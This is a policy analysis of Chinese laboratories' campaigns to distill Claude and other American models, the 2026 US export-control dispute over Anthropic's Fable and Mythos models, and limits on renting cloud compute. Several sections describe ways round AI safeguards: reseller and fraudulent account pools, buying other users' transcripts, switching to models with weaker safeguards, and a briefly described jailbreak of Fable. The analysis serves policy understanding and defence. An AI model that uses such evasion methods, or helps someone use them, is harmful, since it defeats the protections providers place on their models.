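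In a June letter to US lawmakers, Anthropic also named Alibaba. It said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave figures for five laboratories. The daily averages in the table assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

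| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers two weeks instead of three months, so DeepSeek was using Claude at more than three times the rate. The September figure for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The account numbers are harder to reconcile. In June Anthropic counted more than 25,000 accounts. In September it described one pool of nearly 5,000 and a second of unstated size, with more than 3,500 accounts in use at the peak of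 almost 3 million exchanges a day.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of distillation, because the laboratories used Claude for several purposes. Alibaba used it to help build the systems in which it trains its own models. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek sometimes passed their customers' questions to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It saved at least some of the answers for training, but it was also serving its customers with a competitor's product that it had not paid for, at least under its own name.

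The September report also names two other laboratories but gives no count for either. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes MiniMax secretly set up a reseller through a shell company so that it could keep copies of what passed through. The reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own.

### How Anthropic traced the traffic

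For the February report, Anthropic compared internet addresses, the technical information attached to each request and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own systems. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours.

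Such evidence can be very strong, especially when it leads to named employees. But Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the match. It also competes with the laboratories it accuses and campaigns for export controls that would hold them back. Its counts could be too low, because they omit campaigns it failed to detect. They could also be too high, because several laboratories used the same resellers, and some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

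US agencies have since backed the general accusation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) had extracted data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's list includes all of these companies except StepFun, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. It is unclear how much the agencies relied on what US AI companies had told them, so the advisory may not be fully independent confirmation.

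### Why the blocks leak

An AI company usually uses a customer's internet address, payment method and sign-up details to judge where the customer is. A reseller in a permitted country can supply all three. It opens accounts under its own name or false names, passes on requests from customers in China and returns the answers. The requests appear to the AI company to come from the reseller's country, such as Singapore or Japan.

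Banning accounts one at a time does little against resellers. Anthropic found one running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some resellers also use stolen login details, so the account belongs to a legitimate customer. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and act against all of them together.

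Resellers also spread their requests across several companies' models and the clouds that resell them, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. Sharing information helps, and Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies all have reasons to do it. But a laboratory can still move to whichever provider protects its models least. Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable's answers on hacking problems, then gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

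The trade in transcripts is even harder for a provider to stop. SenseTime did not need an account, because the conversations it bought were someone else's, perhaps those of a paying customer in a permitted country who used an app that kept copies. Checking who was using the model would not have caught that purchase.

Forwarding questions can also give barred users access to an American model without their knowledge. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what he or she took to be Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot sent the request to Claude. Anthropic's terms exist partly to keep its models away from the Chinese military, but this customer got Claude's help without trying to evade them. The forwarding also exposed the footage to an American company. DeepSeek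 likewise forwarded requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database.

The companies cannot keep every barred user out, so they have tried to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because the laboratories most want to copy the step-by-step reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers to users suspected of training other models on them. But companies will sometimes suspect the wrong customers, who will then get worse answers without knowing why.

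Withholding a model from the public seems to work better. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected organisations. But Anthropic gives up nearly all of a model's potential customers by restricting it this way.

### The replies from China

The published replies have come mainly from the Chinese government. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar accusation, made by the White House in April 2026, "pure slander". China's Ministry of Commerce answered the September advisory a day later. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a ministry spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard. The spokesperson said China would take countermeasures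 if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

Alibaba had not answered questions from the state-owned Global Times when the newspaper covered the June letter (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026), and it did not immediately respond to Reuters in September (Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry, told the Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and preserve a monopoly. Anthropic named SenseTime itself less than three months later.

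DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. It told reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. It accepted that the web pages it trained on would have included some text written by AI.

The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and Anthropic agrees. AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission and using false accounts to do it, and the ministry's defence of the technique addresses neither. However, breaching a company's terms is not automatically a crime, so the ministry's complaint that the advisory lacked a legal basis is stronger than its denial of the facts.

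### How much distillation contributed to Chinese models

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Neither quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out.

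The laboratories probably collected enough material to improve their models. The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek's distillation of its own model, R1. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and it scored 72.6% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A second copy, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning instead, scored 47%. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times as many as DeepSeek's examples, though they vary widely in usefulness. Anthropic also reports from its own experiments that distillation can produce significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, and that the gains can extend to subjects the exchanges barely cover.

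But training on a much better model's outputs helps a small model more than it helps one already close to the frontier. DeepSeek cautioned in its paper that going beyond the current frontier might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

A rough calculation shows where distillation saves computing power and where it does not. Suppose that each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. All of them together would come to about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 learned from 14.8 trillion in pre-training, about fifty times as many, so distilled answers could not have replaced that stage. To estimate the computing needed to train on them, multiply the tokens by six and by the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which is 37 billion for V3:

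**6 × 37 billion × 300 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10²² operations**

A Chinese company renting just under the limit in BIS's November rule would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second and could finish in two and a half days. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, as coding sessions often are, it would need less than a month.

Training on another model's answers takes relatively few chips once a laboratory has a good base model. This weakens the argument in Anthropic's February report that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. Building the base model and doing large-scale reinforcement learning both take far more chips, and chip controls can still slow them.

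Evidence about particular models varies in quality. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic, however, says that the campaigns it traced targeted its Opus models.

The advisory is least convincing on DeepSeek. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, came out after R1 did, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, after that period had ended. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant those. If so, much of the list is not evidence of how DeepSeek trained the original R1, which alarmed Washington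 in January 2025. Mahmood told Congress that DeepSeek created R1 by distillation and cited DeepSeek's paper, which describes the use of external data, but that data need not have come from an American model.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. When DeepSeek published the figure, it said the amount covered only V3's final training run and none of the earlier research.

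Comparing finished models does not show whether a laboratory learned mainly by copying. In its technical report on V4, DeepSeek estimated that the model trailed the best ones by three to six months, according to Lawfare. A laboratory that relied on copying would tend to stay a few months behind, since it can only copy a model that already exists. But DeepSeek also lost time trying to train V4 on Huawei's chips before it went back to Nvidia's, and a shortage of computing power would cause a similar delay. Benchmark scores can also mislead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distilled models can appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, ASIS International reported. Those models may not do as well on other tasks.

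Measuring the contribution directly would require training the same model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. Only the Chinese laboratories have the data to do that, and they have no reason to publish the result.

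## Government limits on foreign use of frontier models

US export law does not normally require a company to hold a licence before letting users in China query an AI model hosted in the United States. The main barrier to such use is the company's terms of service. For 18 days in June 2026, however, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew them worldwide. Commerce lifted the requirement after negotiating with the company, without settling whether using a model over a network can count as an export. Members of Congress have proposed cutting off Chinese users and punishing laboratories that copy American models, but none of these proposals had become law by early December.

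### A question from Shenzhen

Suppose a foreign developer works for an ordinary software company and an American provider accepts her as a customer. Only her prompt and the model's answer cross the border. BIS concluded in 2014 that letting a foreign customer use a program on a server in this way was not an export.

A model's answer to a user abroad leaves the country, and it might be controlled. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover "technology", which includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Most answers would still need no licence. Advice on fixing a shopping app has nothing to do with a controlled product, and the EAR don't cover published information, so the model could give a textbook explanation of how chips are made. But a detailed, unpublished method for building part of a restricted chipmaking machine might need a licence.

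This distinction would be hard to apply, for example, to hacking. BIS controls technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences to extract data or take control, but it exempts information that people exchange to get a vulnerability fixed. If the developer asks the model to explain a flaw in some code, the answer might need a licence when she is building an attack tool but not when she is helping to repair the program, and the provider may see the same request in both cases.

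It is also unclear who would be exporting a model's answer. In 2009 BIS reasoned that a cloud customer exports the results of its own computations, which makes sense when the customer supplies the program and the data. But a model's owner supplies most of the knowledge in the answer, so BIS would have a better case for treating the owner as the exporter. Licensing officers could not review millions of answers a day before they went out, so in practice a licence requirement for certain answers would oblige the provider to filter them.

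The provider would need a licence for the service itself if it knew the developer worked for Chinese military intelligence. Otherwise, BIS would probably need new authority to control the exchange as a whole. The House version of the Remote Access Security Act would provide it, but the Senate version would not because it covers only rented infrastructure.

### Whether answering Chinese customers counts towards the November threshold

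The November 2026 rule probably does not apply to a model run in Virginia, because the chips there have not left the country. If the provider runs the model in Malaysia instead, it has to know whether the computing power it uses to answer the Shenzhen company's questions counts towards the rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP.

The rule's wording gives BIS grounds to argue that it covers API access. The requirement covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, provided "to or for" a listed company. An API customer does not control the chips, but the chips perform calculations for its benefit. BIS also said it wanted to restrict computing power that could be used for "training or running" advanced models, and an API customer pays someone else to run one.

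The opposing reading is that the customer is buying answers rather than access to computing power. Online banks and search engines also perform calculations for Chinese companies, but few people would say this gives those companies access to computing power. When it announced the rule, BIS described the problem as "remote computing arrangements" that get around existing restrictions. Someone who can only query a finished model has not got around the chip restrictions the way Tencent can by renting 100,000 chips. This seems the better reading for an ordinary chatbot, but it is weaker for a service that reserves a cluster for one customer or lets the customer train a version of the model.

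Even if API use counts, few customers would reach the threshold alone. Anthropic attributed about 1.6 million exchanges a day with Claude to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Suppose each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and the model was the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 74 billion operations per token here:

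**1.6 million × 2,000 × 74 billion ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second**

If the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed, which is plausible for running a model, this takes about 440,000 TPP, which is equivalent to 28 H100s and less than 4% of the threshold. But Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, and coding sessions can be very long. A model ten times as large, with exchanges ten times as long, would need almost four times the threshold.

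How BIS counts chips matters more than these assumptions. A provider usually spreads requests over a large pool of chips, any of which might handle a request from China. If BIS counted the whole pool, one Chinese customer could put a large data centre over the limit. Counting only the share of the pool that Chinese customers use would leave most providers well below it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse Chinese customers, so this question is most urgent for companies that resell their models and for foreign operators that offer published models through an API. For example, a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek's models for customers in China would need an answer before ordering more chips.

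### Proposals since DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Nine days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban AI technology exports to China, AI technology imports from China, joint research with Chinese institutions, and American investment in Chinese AI. Wilful violators could go to prison. The bill attracted attention mainly because the import ban might have made it a crime to download DeepSeek's models.

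The bill's effect on the developer in Shenzhen is less clear. A ban on exporting AI technology would stop an American company from sending her its model's weights, but it would stop the company from letting her query the model only if access or an answer counted as an export. The bill appears to have remained in committee, and it will lapse when this Congress ends.

In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House Select Committee on China concluded that the company had very likely used distillation to copy American models unlawfully. The committee recommended controls on remote access to data centres and to models trained on American chips. These controls would cover APIs as well as rented chips. The recommendation had no legal force, and the remote-access bill that the House passed nine months later left BIS to decide whether to control models.

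By 2026 officials were paying more attention to distillation. In his April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios promised to share information about distillation campaigns with American companies and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Neither his memo nor the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI made it illegal to serve a Chinese customer.

The main bill on the subject, Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Attacks Act, would set up a process for identifying foreign companies that extract the capabilities of closed American models, and would allow sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026.

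The effect of such a law would depend heavily on the type of sanction. As with chip rentals, a laboratory on the Entity List could still buy access to a model if an API call is not an export. Treasury sanctions that block a company's property generally also bar Americans from providing it with services. These sanctions would make it illegal for an American provider to knowingly serve the laboratory, and could discourage banks and foreign suppliers from dealing with it. But the laboratories in Anthropic's reports were already using false accounts and resellers, and harsher consequences would not make them easier to catch.

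Mandatory identity checks might help limit foreign use of frontier models. The 2024 proposal to require them of cloud providers probably excluded model APIs, and extending it to APIs would mean checking far more people. A company that leases out AI clusters may have only a few dozen large customers, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

Exempting light users would reduce the burden but would exempt most of the accounts used for distillation. In the campaign that Anthropic described to lawmakers in June, accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day, a number that a busy programmer could easily exceed. To catch these accounts, a law would have to require providers to look for accounts that work together, as Anthropic now does voluntarily, or to check everyone.

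### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos was available only to selected organisations. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it not to provide either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

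The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reported a jailbreak, or a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides gave very different accounts of how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

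Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

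Anthropic's claim about other models was a serious objection because anyone could test it by giving those models the same code, but it did not settle whether the technique might work on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. It argued that a policy of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

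Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not restrict. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national, including those in the United States.

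Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS impose licence requirements by letter to keep items from foreign military intelligence. That section covers particular uses and users in a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, so it is hard to see how it could justify a licence requirement for a hospital in Norway. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* noted that Lutnick had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

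The other ground, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of ECRA and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It fits the order's breadth better because it has no list of countries, and it expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required as one form of interim control. But ECRA sets out a process for deciding which technologies qualify. On 18 June members of Congress asked the department whether it had completed the required interagency consultation and given public notice before treating the two models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

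### Who lost access

The order covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, as well as organisations incorporated outside the United States. Even at Anthropic's own offices, a German researcher without a green card needed a licence to work with the models. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could exclude some of the people best able to fix the problem that worried the government.

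Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including American customers who were still allowed to use Fable. Its other models remained available.

The order barely changed who was allowed to use the models in China, because Anthropic already barred users there. The people who lost lawful access were mostly Americans and customers in friendly countries. An export control was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. The order protected against that criminal only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so Americans lost access too.

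Officials and commentators disagreed about the motive. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on formal testing or an agreed threshold, and said it was hard to tell whether safety or hostility to Anthropic motivated it. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thought the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern, even if disproportionate. He rejected the idea, popular in Europe, that Washington was deliberately showing allies it could switch off their AI.

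### How the controls ended

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated daily with the government. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners" without a licence. The permission covered the partners' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic could therefore restrict access by organisation without checking each user's nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but that the letter did not elaborate.

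Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after BIS reassessed the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as cleared for release to US organisations, according to MLex's summary of its statement in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model needed an export licence by then, so the narrower clearance for Mythos 5 suggests that the government still influenced releases after the formal controls ended.

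On the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos, OpenAI similarly limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved, although it had received no comparable public order.

President Trump had signed an executive order earlier in June that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share their most advanced models with the government before release. Just Security noted that the order expressly created no mandatory licensing, and argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed it without statutory authority. But a developer that declines to take part now knows that the Commerce Department may send it a letter like the one Anthropic received. In October, Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*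 (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only".

The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August without publishing it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it limits which foreign customers a developer may serve, or only when the developer may release a model.

### Was access to the models an export?

Lutnick's letter required a licence to export the models, transfer them abroad, or release them to foreign nationals inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Ordinary users of Fable never received the model itself, so the requirement, read literally, might not have covered them, although it would have covered foreign employees who handled the weights. But Lutnick plainly meant to control use, since he later wrote of permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)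 described this as expanding laws on the transfer of technology to cover "mere usage".

BIS's past statements are the main obstacle to that approach. When it revised its definitions in 2016, it said that a release must reveal the technology and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A Fable user sees the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code. The essay in Harvard Law Review therefore called it "a considerable stretch" to treat a conversation with the model as a release of it. The legal theory behind the order also conflicts with the 2014 opinion on hosted software.

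The Commerce Department's best reply is that a laboratory can reproduce part of a model through distillation, as Anthropic itself has warned, so controlling only the weights leaves a large gap.

The essay answered by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but BIS does not count giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. By the same logic, the possibility that someone could laboriously copy a model should not make every conversation with it a release. Distillation also produces a new model with different weights, and most of Fable's users were not attempting it.

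The government could instead try to control the answers. Rozenshtein suggested that an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might be "technology" under the EAR, because it could be information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user does receive the answer. But it would not easily have justified the June order, because Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole and identified no controlled items that their answers would help produce. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, a point on which the two sides disagreed.

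Anthropic might have had another defence, because the EAR exempt published software. The essay called this a "plausible out", given how widely Anthropic had distributed Fable. But this defence is in tension with the argument that users never receive the model, since a company that keeps its weights secret has published very little of the model, even if millions of people use it.

BIS could reduce the uncertainty by defining remote use of certain models as an export in its regulations. Companies could then argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under ECRA, which refers to shipping, transmitting, releasing and transferring. Legislation would settle the matter more securely, and the House has passed the Remote Access Security Act to do so.

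### The exemption for information and the First Amendment

If export law proves too narrow, a president could turn to IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute behind the 2024 cloud proposal and most US sanctions. Under IEEPA, the government would not have to prove that anything was exported. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services.

Unlike ECRA, IEEPA exempts "informational materials". Under the Berman Amendment, the president may not use the statute to regulate their import or export, even indirectly. The law's examples include publications, films and photographs, and Congress extended the protection to any format or medium. Federal judges relied on the amendment in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A model's answer is usually text, so a developer in Shenzhen who queries a model hosted in Virginia could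 be said to be importing information.

The government would reply that the model's answer did not exist until she asked for it. The Treasury has long held that the exemption covers only materials that are already finished when the parties make their deal. Under that view, an American company could sell her an existing computer manual, but having a model write one for her would be a service. This argument is somewhat persuasive for custom programming, but less so for a question that the model answers with facts anyone could look up. The exemption also excludes some material that the export rules control, which might include instructions for an attack tool.

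The company Legion Legaltech cited the Berman Amendment in a lawsuit against the June order, which it filed in Washington on 23 June. That argument faced an additional difficulty because Lutnick had relied on ECRA, not IEEPA. The lawsuit also argued that access to a model over a network was not a release under the export rules. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit was filed.

The First Amendment applies whichever statute the government uses. A developer in Shenzhen probably cannot invoke it, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans can invoke it, including those who want to send information abroad. In 2000, a federal appeals court hearing a challenge to export controls on encryption held that computer source code is protected speech.

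It is uncertain how far that protection extends to an AI model. The case for protecting weights is weaker than the case for protecting source code, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. A model's answers look much more like speech, but the provider does not choose or even see most of them, and courts have not settled whether they are the provider's own expression. An American who uses a model to write an article or a program has a stronger claim to protection, and the June order interrupted that work for Americans as well as for foreigners.

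Even if the First Amendment applies, the government could win. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning TikTok in the United States, where it had roughly 170 million users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that Congress was responding to a national-security risk, the collection of Americans' data, rather than trying to suppress particular opinions. The government could use similar reasoning to defend a law barring companies headquartered in China from using the most capable models, especially if Congress had evidence of distillation or military use.

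The June order would have been harder to defend on this ground because it applied to nearly everyone outside the United States, gave no reasons and had no end date. Courts are particularly suspicious of laws that require people to get official permission before they speak, and generally expect them to provide clear standards and prompt decisions. ECRA limits legal challenges, but a company can still bring a constitutional one.

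## Whether to cut off access or keep it under supervision

The November 2026 rule requires a licence before Chinese companies can rent large numbers of American chips, and BIS decides each application case by case. BIS could cut off access by refusing nearly every application, or it could approve most of them on condition that the operator reports what its customer is doing. The better choice depends mainly on how quickly Chinese companies could replace the chips they lost, and on whether the US government would actually supervise the rentals it allowed.

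For very large clusters, the evidence so far favours cutting off access, at least for the next year or two. Chinese companies are short of chips and cannot make enough of their own, and nobody has built the systems needed to supervise access. The case for cutting off access is much weaker for small rentals and most model APIs.

### How short of computing power Chinese developers are

People who want to cut off access argue that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. If so, renting it through the cloud lets them get what the chip controls are meant to deny them.

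Chinese developers largely agree that they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that this shortage was what kept China's top laboratories from catching up, according to a transcript described in Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups, speaking at a conference hosted by Tsinghua University, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at less than 20%.

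Companies rarely turn away paying customers to make a shortage look worse, though they sometimes exaggerate one to excuse slow progress. In April 2026 Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package because it lacked computing power, and its premium package often sold out. Tencent and Baidu set quotas for heavy users, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026).

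Chinese factories cannot soon make up for the loss of rented chips. In his June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, David Feith, a former National Security Council official who supports tighter controls, cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They put Huawei's output for the year at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so Huawei would make the equivalent of roughly 160,000 to 400,000 H100s. Chinese companies could reportedly rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, 1.7 to 4.3 times as much. Alibaba and others also make AI chips, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.

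How much renting adds to China's computing power, in percentage terms, depends on how much China already has, and estimates of that differ. The 60% increase estimated by IAPS implies a starting total of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, which implies a total of 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated 2.8 million. If neither of these larger totals already includes rented chips, renting would add 34% to Epoch AI's total or 24% to ChinaTalk's.

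A single customer may rent far less. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Tan (2026) cites the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, which used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan thinks that is enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train one. This is true of the very largest models, but if the chips were B200s running at 40% of their peak speed, INF Tech could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about 17 days.

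The most direct evidence came after the November rule. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, called the restrictions "unfortunate" and admitted that the company's next model would take longer to train. His admission suggests that Tencent had been counting on rented chips for training, which its contracts alone could not show. Alibaba warned that the rule might affect some of its data-centre plans outside China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

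Cutting off cloud access would hinder some military uses less than others. Tan points out that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on site, whereas the cloud is good enough for training models and analysing intelligence.

### Would denial speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The main objection to cutting off access is that it would push China to make its own chips sooner. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found that Chinese chip development had accelerated as American controls tightened. It also argued that scarcity had probably encouraged more efficient models, such as those using DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. But this evidence is correlational, and Beijing was already spending heavily on chips for its own reasons.

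Feith replied that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, so it does not need controls to motivate it. He is probably right about the Chinese government. His examples are weaker evidence about private companies, which choose suppliers partly based on what else is available. Two weeks after the November rule took effect, TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported that all three companies were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives, as opponents of denial had predicted.

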